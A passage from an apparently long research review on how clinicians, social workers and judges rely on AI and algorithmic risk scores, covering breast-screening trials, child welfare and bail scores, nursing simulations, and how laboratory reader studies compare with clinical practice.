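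The problem also occurs with systems other than Google's. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examines 18 interval cancers in women who had had breast surgery or had clips left from a biopsy. The tool gave ten of these examinations an intermediate or elevated score, but it marked the area where cancer was later found in only three of them and a different area in the other seven.

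The London pairs may not closely resemble readers in a live program. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' Swedish reader study, radiologists without AI flagged 59% of the mammograms, while the original screening radiologists had flagged 34%. However, half of those mammograms showed cancer, and the London cases were much closer to an ordinary screening population.

### Good results without good reliance

The design of most of these studies protects radiologists from one kind of over-reliance. In GEMINI, the AI's result stayed hidden until the usual readers had finished, and in PRAIM, the safety net alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal. These studies therefore show how radiologists respond when an AI result contradicts their own reading, but little about how they respond when they see a reassuring AI finding before looking at the images.

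PRAIM's "normal" tag allows a rough check, because the software scored examinations in both groups but showed its results only in the AI-supported viewer and its worklist.

| Examinations the AI considered normal | Number | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 154,891 | 1,905 (1.2%) | 20 |
| Control group | 107,164 | 1,162 (1.1%) | 25 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among these women, but would have found 36 at the control group's rate. They recalled these women about as often as the control group did, so the tag does not seem to have made them less willing to recall, but it may have made them less attentive. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. However, easy examinations take less time anyway, and the researchers could not measure times in the control group.

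This is weak evidence of over-reliance. The difference between 20 and 36 cancers is at the edge of what chance would produce, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI. Some radiologists in the control group had probably seen the tag in the worklist before they switched to other software. The researchers suggest that automation bias from the tag might even be useful if it discourages needless recalls, but the raw counts don't show this effect.

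If the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the loss would be hard to see in the study's main result, because the safety net led to 204 diagnoses. The total number of cancers found combines the AI's benefits and harms. It can rise even when radiologists accept some false reassurance and reject some correct alerts, though it would have risen further if they had done neither.

The gain in MASAI could have occurred even if radiologists hardly relied on individual pieces of advice. The AI assigned a second radiologist to the examinations with the highest scores, which should help even if nobody looks at its marks. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the original plan also called for automatically recalling the 1% of women at highest risk, except for obvious false positives. Following such a rule is very different from deciding whether to believe an alert, and it could have accounted for nearly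 half of the recalls, since radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group at the interim analysis.

For a screening program, deciding which examinations get more attention may be more practical than teaching radiologists when to trust the AI. PRAIM's researchers simulated a further step, in which no radiologist reads the examinations tagged normal. The estimated gain in cancers found would fall only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would be 15% lower than without AI. In the AI group, reading those examinations led to about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found. That is worthwhile if missing a cancer is considered as bad as 162 needless recalls, but not if it is considered as bad as 24.

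### Radiologists' patience with false alarms

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) asked 65 radiologists what they thought of software they used daily to detect bleeding inside the skull, which can kill within hours if doctors miss it. The radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals across the United States.

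| Statement | Radiologists who agreed (of 65) |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 12 (18%) |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 22 (34%) |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 (35%) |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 33 (51%) |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3%) |
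| I look less carefully when the AI finds nothing | 4 (6%) |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 21 (32%) |

Radiologists may find false alarms hard to tolerate, even though a missed bleed is much worse, because they would find most bleeds without help. In an invented set of 1,000 scans, 40 show a bleed, and the radiologist would overlook two of them. If the AI catches one of those two and wrongly flags 5% of the other 960 scans, she has to dismiss 48 false alarms for one bleed she would have missed. If each takes a minute or two, patients are clearly better off with the AI. But she is interrupted 48 times, and she may later think she would have noticed the one extra bleed anyway. Several radiologists did write that the software mostly found obvious bleeds.

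Twelve of 23 specialists in brain imaging thought that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of the 42 other radiologists. Their view may be reasonable, because they have the least to gain from help with bleeds. This also means that two people reading the same scan can be right to rely on an aid to different degrees.

Many of the comments already contained information that could go into a behavior description. Radiologists had noticed that false alarms tended to come from calcium deposits near the membrane between the two halves of the brain, artifacts next to the skull, and patient movement. A radiologist who knows this can dismiss such flags quickly and take others more seriously. Without that knowledge, frequent false alarms may lead a radiologist to distrust every flag. Twenty of the 65 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions,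 and 13 wanted more feedback or training.

Self-reports are a poor guide to over-reliance. Only four radiologists thought they looked less carefully after a negative result, but in reader studies even very experienced radiologists missed more cancers when the AI had missed them too. People may not notice when their attention drops. The answer about conflicting advice is also hard to interpret, because a radiologist can take a second look at a flagged scan without trusting the flag.

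The legal worry arose because the AI's result sometimes arrived after the radiologist had signed her report, when it was too late to help her decide but could still be used against her. One radiologist wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me."

### What radiologists learn about the software

PRAIM radiologists received training on the software's functions before they used the AI, including how to interpret its "normal" tags and alerts. From a behavior description, they would also learn for which women a "normal" tag is less reliable. Screening found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the AI tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. The true number must be higher, because most of these women had no further tests and the count excludes interval cancers. A radiologist looking at a dense breast would need the same figure for dense breasts alone.

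Trials report results by breast density, but these results describe the radiologists and the AI together. In PRAIM, detection rose by 19% for women with dense breasts and 17% for other women. In MASAI, sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). An AI can miss more cancers in dense breasts than in other breasts and still help most with dense ones, because radiologists also find them difficult.

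Professional guidance calls for information about limits, but in general terms. Brady and colleagues recommend that users learn the risks and limits of AI models, and that hospitals test a model on their own patients before introducing it and watch for changes in accuracy afterwards. The EU's AI Act is more specific. Its 2024 text requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state, where appropriate, how the system performs on particular groups of people. This requirement had not yet taken effect for medical devices in October 2026. It would apply to a warning about women with dense breasts, but less obviously to a warning about small tumors or misplaced marks, because those concern images rather than groups of people.

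Reliable figures for subgroups require a lot of data. Warren and colleagues compared reading with and without AI in 29 subgroups and found no notable differences. But even with 45,602 women and more than three years of follow-up, 25 of the subgroups contained fewer than 300 women with cancer, too few for precise estimates of sensitivity. A manufacturer could truthfully report finding no weak subgroups after a study that was unlikely to detect one.

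Small studies can still suggest where an AI aid might fail. Earlier breast surgery would be a useful condition to include in a behavior description, because the radiologist can see it in the patient's record. The FDA-approved tool gave a low score to eight of 18 interval cancers in women with earlier surgery or a biopsy clip. However, all 18 had escaped screening, so they do not show what share of all cancers the tool misses in such women.

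A figure that was right when the manufacturer measured it may be wrong for a particular hospital. In Aberdeen, the AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same center. The manufacturer had advised recalibrating the AI first, but there was no time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system also needed new thresholds when researchers ran it on current examinations at 12 British sites. The manufacturer of the AI used in PRAIM updated its models three times during the study's 20 months, and each update could have made earlier figures out of date.

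## Risk scores in child welfare, courts and nursing

An aid can also go wrong between updates without its users knowing. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare hotline workers began using a computer-generated risk score in August 2016. Nobody appears to have told the workers that some of the scores were wrong, but they mostly kept their correct suspicions when the score didn't support them, which radiologists in reader studies often failed to do with AI.

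### A fault in a child welfare score

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and summarizes hundreds of items in the county's records. It reflects how likely the hotline is to get another report about a child in the family, or how likely the county is to place the child outside the home. If the placement score reached 18, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

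De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, report that database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of real entries, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had little or none. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were identical or close, but some were far off.

The fault created a natural experiment, because two calls could show the same score even though the model, working properly, would have rated one family as much riskier. Workers who simply followed the displayed score would have been equally likely to investigate either family.

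| What the screen showed | Share of calls investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers compensated much better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. They investigated calls that should have been labeled mandatory about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. But they also investigated more than half of the calls that were labeled mandatory by mistake, and below the highest scores they showed no clear sign of discounting overestimates. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in mammography, where experienced readers resisted false alarms but accepted false reassurance.

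Fear of leaving a child in danger might explain the difference. If so, workers could act on that fear only by choosing different families to investigate, because the county already investigates as many as its resources allow. The share of calls investigated stayed at about 45% after the score was introduced. The rule about supervisors also made some false alarms harder to reject.

The workers had information that the faulty scores lacked. They heard the call, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of these factors helped, but they couldn't vary them, and they wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

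Workers could have produced these results without recognizing the faulty scores. Someone who relies heavily on her own reading of a call will tend to end up closer to the correct score than to the faulty one, even if she notices nothing odd. This self-reliance offers some protection against faults that nobody has discovered, which a behavior description can't do. It also leads workers to reject some correct scores. They declined to investigate 29% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, though the calls themselves may have given them good reasons.

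"Correct" here means the score the model should have displayed, which may differ from the child's true danger. The investigators' findings give some independent support for the recalculated scores. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. A weakness is that the recalculation sometimes used records that had changed since the call, for example when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator. If the investigations themselves added information that raised the recalculated scores, the original scores of investigated families would wrongly appear too low. The researchers think such changes mattered less than the fault.

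### A trial in which workers knew what the score left out

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar score in a randomized trial involving 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also consult the score, and their notes show that they consulted it at least 73% of the time.

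Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also improved, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The notes suggest that the score led them to talk more about things it did not measure, such as changes in a family's circumstances.

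Before the trial, the workers had learned from examples where the score could mislead them. The score reflected a family's history but not the current allegation. A child with no history could therefore have a low score despite a clear report of sexual abuse, which the law required the county to investigate. A child with a long history could have a high score even if the new report described nothing that legally counted as abuse or neglect.

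This training resembles a behavior description, and it told workers what to do in each case. But all the teams received it, so the trial can't show how much it contributed. The training also described a weakness that follows from how the developers built the score. A radiologist can't work out that an aid misses more cancers in dense breasts just by knowing that it reads mammograms.

### Bail decisions and the error nobody sees

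After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person can go free until trial on a promise to return or must first deposit money, called cash bail. The two possible errors harm different people. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the victim suffers, and the judge may well hear about it. If the judge sets bail for someone who would have committed no crime, that person may spend weeks in jail needlessly. This second error normally stays hidden because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

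The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw the assessment only if the case number was even. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial in Utah with 9,855 cases.

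The table shows how often judges' decisions matched the recommendation, calculated from the published figures. Judges in the "not shown" column decided without seeing the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Match when not shown | Match when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: release | 85% | 89% |
| Wisconsin: cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah: release | 20% | 28% |
| Utah: do not simply release | 85% | 84% |

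Seeing the recommendation raised overall agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points in Wisconsin and about 6 in Utah. In Wisconsin, the recommendation made the judge more lenient in some cases and harsher in others, and the judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without it. In Utah, judges became more lenient and released 24% of people instead of 18%, but they still set bail for most of the people whose assessment recommended release.

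It is harder to say whether the score improved decisions. In Utah, 14.0% of the people given cash bail by judges who had not seen a recommendation to release them faced new criminal charges or arrests within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released in line with the recommendation. The judges may have spotted a risk that the score missed, or the first group might have done as well as the second if released.

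Random assignment can avoid this problem. The groups with and without the score should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime if released. If the judge releases more of these people with the score, needless bail must have fallen by the same amount. In the preliminary Wisconsin counts, 494 of the 943 people in the group without the score (52.4%) were released and then committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) in the group with it. Needless bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share of people who were released and then committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both changes could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement. As Grimon and Mills point out, this trial evaluated only one judge.

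### Misleading predictions in simulated intensive care

The nursing evidence comes from a simulation in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. A good rating was high for patients who had an emergency and low for those who did not. Participants worked without AI, with an AI-predicted probability of an emergency, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

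Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, and the notes alone had similar but weaker effects.

Morey and colleagues report results by how right or wrong the AI was on particular cases. The size of the harm therefore describes the worst cases, not how often a hospital would see them.

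The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it. When they saw its misleading predictions, they consistently mistook emergencies for routine cases and routine cases for emergencies. The researchers think participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong, not that they were lazy or knowingly left the decision to it. This closely resembles the reader studies in which radiologists abandoned correct answers. However, nearly all the participants were students, and inexperienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead.

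### What might explain the differences

| | Child welfare | Bail | Nursing simulation | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the AI does not use | The current allegation | The officer's account of the arrest and, in Wisconsin, sometimes the lawyers' statements | Probably little | Little in the image, some in the patient's history |
| Errors that come to light | Needless investigations soon, missed abuse only if something else happens | Wrongful releases, but hardly ever needless bail | None, since there was no patient to follow | Needless recalls soon, missed cancers later |
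| Who bears the cost | The child if missed, the family if investigated needlessly | The public or the arrested person | Nobody | The patient either way, and sometimes the radiologist through liability |
| Chance to withhold | Supervisor or team discussion | None at the first decision, though a later hearing can change it | None beyond a middling rating | A second reader or consensus discussion in some programs |

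The best-supported explanation is that some people had evidence independent of the AI. Hotline workers could use information from the call, which the model did not use, and the Colorado notes suggest that teams combined the score with other information. Radiologists and the nursing participants were mostly interpreting the same data as the AI, so they had less evidence to check a misleading output against. But no study here varied how much other evidence people had. The two bail trials also fit this explanation poorly. Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing, yet the recommendation changed agreement by about as much as it did in Wisconsin.

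Extra evidence can also mislead. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. The judges who did worse were much more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

How feedback affects judges is conjecture. They might become too harsh because they learn only about their lenient mistakes. The Utah judges were harsher than the recommendations, but the Wisconsin judge was more lenient. This comparison is rough because each place sets its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which Virginia judges used risk scores less over time. The judges may have learned something about the scores' errors, or just lost interest.

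The studies also don't test whether it matters who is harmed by an error. A patient could in principle say how many needless recalls she would accept to avoid one missed cancer, because she would bear both harms. A judge has to weigh one person's liberty against another's safety, so no single person can say what the trade-off should be. The Wisconsin analysis from 2020 found that the recommendations might be too severe unless new crimes and missed court dates are harmful enough. A judge who overrules a recommendation to set bail may therefore disagree with how it weighs the harms, not with its estimate of the risk. A description of the score's errors wouldn't settle that disagreement.

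The option to withhold judgment is just as untested. In Allegheny County, the share of calls qualifying for the mandatory label that led to an investigation rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the score. But the county began requiring a supervisor's approval at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a design better suited to this question, a simulation in which clinicians could reject an AI's unsafe treatment advice or ask a senior colleague for help.

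## What simulated studies can and cannot tell about real settings

In a simulation, researchers know the right answer to every case and choose which cases the AI gets wrong, so they can see who follows unsafe advice without endangering a patient. They can also randomly assign people to read about the AI's weaknesses. A hospital could assign warnings at random too, but it would wait years to learn which of the women its radiologists cleared had cancer, and it would collect very few of the errors that matter.

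Suppose 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer and the aid finds 90% of the cancers. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year will see 30 women with cancer, and the aid will miss three of them. The mammography test set in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study held 14 such misses in 60 cases, as many as she would encounter in almost five years. To observe how radiologists handle 300 misses in practice, researchers would need 500,000 examinations, more than in the German PRAIM study.

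Radiologists' mistakes are scarce too. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, wanted to find ten cancers for each of ten Australian readers that the reader had missed in routine screening but a colleague had caught. Five of the readers had fewer than ten such cases in almost five years of records, although the median reader read 6,000 examinations a year.

Because misses are so rare in a clinic, a behavior description could be more useful there than in an experiment. Workers given the AI in the experiments by Cabrera and colleagues saw eight of its errors in about 15 minutes, so some could notice a pattern for themselves. A radiologist would need more than two and a half years to encounter eight misses, and she would learn about many of them late or never.

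It could also make the description easier to ignore. If a fifth of the women and a fifth of the cancers are in the dense-breast group, she will see the warning 1,000 times a year. If the aid finds 60% of the cancers in that group, it will miss a cancer in two or three of those examinations. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether she would still pay attention to the warning after six months.

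### Rare cancers are easier to miss

A simulated study can support the claims that a factor also has an effect in a clinic, that the effect goes in the same direction as in the simulation, and that it is about as large. Research on rare targets is a good test of all three claims because researchers have studied the same question in the laboratory and then in a working hospital.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the original laboratory experiment on the low prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. People searching a series of displays missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When people expect to find nothing, they stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence to report a target. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical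 image perception*, screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so the effect could matter a great deal there.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in an American hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms under invented patient names, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session that they knew was a study.

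The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic, so those cancers were detectable.

Here a laboratory effect seems to have carried over, in the same direction, to specialists at work. Its size is less certain. Only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, so the 30% comes from 50 readings. The two settings also differed in more than prevalence, and interruptions or a long worklist could explain some of the result. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain it, because radiologists should try harder for patients they believe are real.

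Prevalence may also change the effect of a warning about an AI. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), people without medical training looked for cancers that the researchers had pasted into healthy mammograms, with red boxes imitating the marks of an aid. A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer had no detectable effect. In later experiments, one group read that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored, while another read that they were accurate and should be used.

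| | Half the images show cancer | A tenth of the images show cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of boxes that mark a cancer | 57% | 20% |
| Missed cancers when the box was in the wrong place | Fewer with the strong warning (p = 0.04) | No detectable difference |
| False alarms when the box marked healthy tissue | Fewer with the strong warning (p = 0.03) | Fewer with the strong warning (p = 0.005) |

At the lower prevalence, the warning reduced only the less harmful error. If the same happened at a prevalence of 6 per 1,000, telling radiologists to ignore an aid would spare some women a recall without finding more cancers. That is a long extrapolation from experiments with about 20 people in each group. The two columns come from separate experiments, and Kunar and Watson didn't test whether they differ. The warning also covered the whole aid, whereas a behavior description covers one kind of case.

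Still, the result suggests that a warning may not prevent the same errors in a clinic as in a test set with many cancers.

### The same radiologists in the clinic and in a test

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' clinical decisions with their later laboratory readings of the same images. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. This conflicts with the hospital study, in which radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic.

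Soh and colleagues found fairly close agreement between clinical and test readings. Ten readers each reread up to 200 examinations from their own past clinical work under test conditions. Agreement between the two readings was 0.69 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Five other readers read one test set twice under identical conditions, and their agreement with themselves was only 0.77. Much of the difference between clinical and test readings may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, which would also appear if a radiologist read the same image twice at work.

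Readers seemed to find somewhat more cancers in the test than in the clinic, although the difference in sensitivity was not significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found the opposite because radiologists in the clinic had computer-aided diagnosis or extra images that the test left out. Their own result may partly reflect how they built the test sets. A full set contained ten cancers the reader had found in the clinic and ten she had missed, which fixed her clinical sensitivity at 50%. If some of those misses were lapses she wouldn't normally repeat, she would do better on a second reading, even in the clinic.

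Where radiologists take a test seems to have little effect on their performance. *Radiologist Self-training* analyzed 562 test readings by 335 Australian radiologists and found no significant difference in performance between those tested at a workshop and those tested at their workplace. People are more likely to read differently because they know that no patient is waiting or because they expect many cancers.

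A general difference in how radiologists perform in the laboratory and the clinic does not necessarily bias research on AI aids. If a test set makes radiologists 10 percentage points more sensitive both with and without the aid, the difference between the two conditions stays the same. But if the test changes how much they rely on the aid, that difference may not match the one in the clinic. None of these studies compared how the same radiologists respond to wrong AI advice in the laboratory and in the clinic.

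### Expertise, workload, feedback and consequences

In reader studies, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often than experienced ones, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise calls young pathologists the most vulnerable. Expertise therefore seems to reduce the harm from wrong advice but not reverse it. How expertise changes the effect of describing where the AI fails is harder to guess. A specialist can often judge the case herself, so she can do more with a warning, but she may already know that dense breasts are difficult.

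Some findings on lay people don't carry over well to radiologists, even when the task looks similar. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that untrained people missed fewer cancers when they searched the mammogram before the aid's marks appeared. In the Milan study, rating mammograms before seeing the AI's rating hardly protected radiologists from the AI's errors. That study was small and measured something different, but the lay result alone would have made looking first seem more dependable than it is.

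The pace of work also differs. Kunar and Watson's participants took less than two seconds per image on average when half the images showed cancer. Radiologists took almost two minutes per case in Evans and colleagues' laboratory session, and typically 16 to 30 seconds in PRAIM for examinations without an alert. A reader who takes two minutes can check the aid's advice more thoroughly than one who takes 16 seconds.

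Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite research on screening radiologists suggesting that the decline in attention seen in laboratories may not occur in the clinic, where one might expect fatigue to make performance worse than in a short experiment. Routine records are good for studying this kind of question. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analyzed 2,937,312 Norwegian readings by their position in the reader's batch. Records on that scale can reveal small effects of workload, but they cannot show the effect of behavior descriptions unless somebody has varied who receives them.

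Kunar and colleagues also tested feedback and motivation, using untrained participants and no AI. The participants searched 500 images, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, some were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people miss 20%. They missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than people without feedback, but their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue didn't measurably change. Another group was told that they were missing too many cancers and raising too many false alarms. They raised more false alarms and didn't detectably miss fewer cancers.

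A screening radiologist gets nearly the opposite feedback, since she mostly hears about her needless recalls. If she responds to feedback as these participants did, this may make her more reluctant to recall women, an effect that a test set without feedback would not show.

Real consequences are the hardest part of the clinic to imitate in a study. In another of the experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people who read an emotive passage about the dangers of wrong diagnoses missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral one, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses when people searched for a letter T among Ls, but had no detectable effect when they searched mammograms. Because the pledge worked in one laboratory task and apparently failed in another, researchers can't assume that the effect of trying to make people care more will carry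 over to a hospital.

Money is also an imperfect substitute for real consequences. Johnson points out that the bonus in the creature experiment depended on accuracy over the whole task, so no single decision was worth a set amount of money. A radiologist, by contrast, may fear missing a particular woman's cancer.

Clinical consequences and low prevalence may also have opposite effects on recall, since fear of missing a cancer should make a radiologist more likely to recall a patient and the rarity of cancer should make her less likely to. A test set that leaves out both could produce roughly the right recall rate by accident, but that would not make it a good guide to what happens when only one of them changes.

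A scripted AI can also be less accurate than the researchers announced, as in Cabrera and colleagues' experiments. Participants who notice may doubt everything they were told about it, including the behavior descriptions.

### When following wrong advice is the right decision

A person who over-relied on an AI by the usual definition may still have made the best use of the information she had. To call her decision a mistake, researchers need to know what the best decision would have been given that information. That depends on the probability of disease and how harmful each kind of error is, and many experiments leave one or both unstated.

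Prevalence alone can change whether a radiologist should recall a woman whose examination an AI aid has cleared. Suppose the aid has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the radiologist sees a distortion that is seven times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, the radiologist should recall the woman when the odds of cancer exceed 1 to 100.

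| | Screening clinic | Test set in which half the women have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before she looks | 1 to 166 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after she sees the distortion | About 1 to 24 | 7 to 1 |
| Odds after the aid's "clear" | About 1 to 216 | 7 to 9 |
| Best decision | Clear | Recall |

The reader should recall the woman if she appears in the test set, but follow the aid's advice not to recall her if she appears in the clinic. Soh and colleagues asked readers to interpret each examination as they normally would and didn't tell them how many cancers to expect, which is a sensible way to measure normal practice. But if researchers add an aid to such a test and count it as over-reliance whenever a reader decides not to recall a cancer because of the aid, some of the decisions they count would have been right in the reader's clinic.

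The aid's own performance can differ just as much. In the eye-tracking study's test set, 14 of the 20 examinations that the aid cleared showed cancer, because the researchers had selected so many of its failures. A "clear" result in that set was therefore no reassurance, but a radiologist who had read only about the aid's performance in ordinary screening couldn't have known this.

Simulated studies also often don't specify how serious each kind of error is. A participant who is told only to be accurate may treat all errors alike, while a radiologist in the same study may weigh some errors more heavily than others, as she does at work. The two could then make different decisions about the same image, and both could be right given how they weigh the errors.

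Researchers can avoid much of this by telling participants the prevalence, the aid's error rates and how many points they lose for each error. They can then calculate the best score available to someone with the same information and report how far each participant falls short. The experiment with squares of dots did this, which made it possible to tell that people moved their cutoffs only part of the way. This is harder with mammograms because nobody knows exactly how much evidence a radiologist gets from an image. Researchers would have to estimate it from her unaided readings.

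Despite this ambiguity, the finding holds that wrong advice changes what radiologists do, because researchers can measure that change without deciding whether it was a mistake.

### Whether to judge clinical AI by reliance at all

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues more broadly that researchers judge clinical AI too much by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Adam Perer co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 study that introduced behavior descriptions.

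They argue that doctors rarely just accept or reject advice. They may follow part of it, or follow it only when a case is urgent. Experiments may also present the AI's advice at an unrealistic point in the workflow. A recommendation that influences doctors in a study is useless in a hospital if it appears after they have placed the order. Experiments also tend to leave out everything around the decision. In a hospital, a wrong AI diagnosis might prompt a doctor to order a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient anyway. Doctors may find unplanned uses for an AI too, such as showing its explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

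These are good reasons to be careful with results from intensive care or treatment planning, where doctors have many options. They apply less to breast screening, where the radiologist does have to choose between recalling a woman and clearing her. The point about later tests also applies mainly to false alarms. If a radiologist wrongly clears a woman because the aid did, the screening program has no reason to order a test that would reveal the mistake.

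Wrong advice can also have a large effect. In the Brown University group's chest X-ray study, radiologists missed far more cancers when images were falsely labeled normal. The increase may be smaller in a hospital, but the result is still relevant to whether hospitals should show such labels.

Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in realistic work, for example by having radiologists write their diagnosis in free text, as they would for a patient. They also warn that results may not carry over from one role for an AI to another. If an aid only chooses which examinations get a second reader, for example, a behavior description might be more useful to the person who sets its cutoff than to the radiologist.

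### An experiment on descriptions and costs

An experiment could test directly whether radiologists use a behavior description differently when a missed cancer costs more. Researchers would randomly assign radiologists to one of four versions, which would either include or omit a description of the aid's weakness in dense breasts and set the cost of a missed cancer at either 30 or 100 times that of a needless recall. All participants would learn the cancer prevalence, the aid's overall error rates and the payoffs. They could recall a woman, clear her or pay for a second look.

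At least one study has controlled radiologists' cutoffs. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019), five radiologists read the same 200 mammograms under different target recall rates. Setting a payoff for each error would be closer to this report's question, because radiologists would have to work out for themselves how many women to recall.

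The penalty for a second look must be set carefully. In the earlier example of the woman with dense breasts whom the aid has cleared, the odds of cancer are 1 to 216 for a radiologist who has not read the description and 1 to 54 for one who has. The table gives the best decision if a needless recall loses 1 point and a second look would show for certain whether she has cancer.

| | Ratio 30, no description | Ratio 30, description | Ratio 100, no description | Ratio 100, description |
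|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second look available | Clear | Clear | Clear | Recall |
| Second look costs 0.7 points | Clear | Clear | Clear | Second look |
| Second look costs 0.3 points | Clear | Second look | Second look | Second look |

When the second look is cheaper, the description should change the decision only at the lower cost ratio, because at the higher ratio everyone should ask for a second look anyway. Researchers who didn't calculate this in advance might conclude that high costs make radiologists ignore descriptions, even though the radiologists had chosen correctly.

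Simulated studies have to compromise on prevalence. Evans and colleagues considered it prohibitive to have radiologists read thousands of normal cases in a laboratory. Suppose instead that 200 radiologists each read 500 examinations. At 30 seconds per examination, this would take each radiologist a little over four hours. Ten of the 500 examinations show cancer, a prevalence of 2%. Five of the cancers are in dense breasts, and the aid misses two of these and no others.

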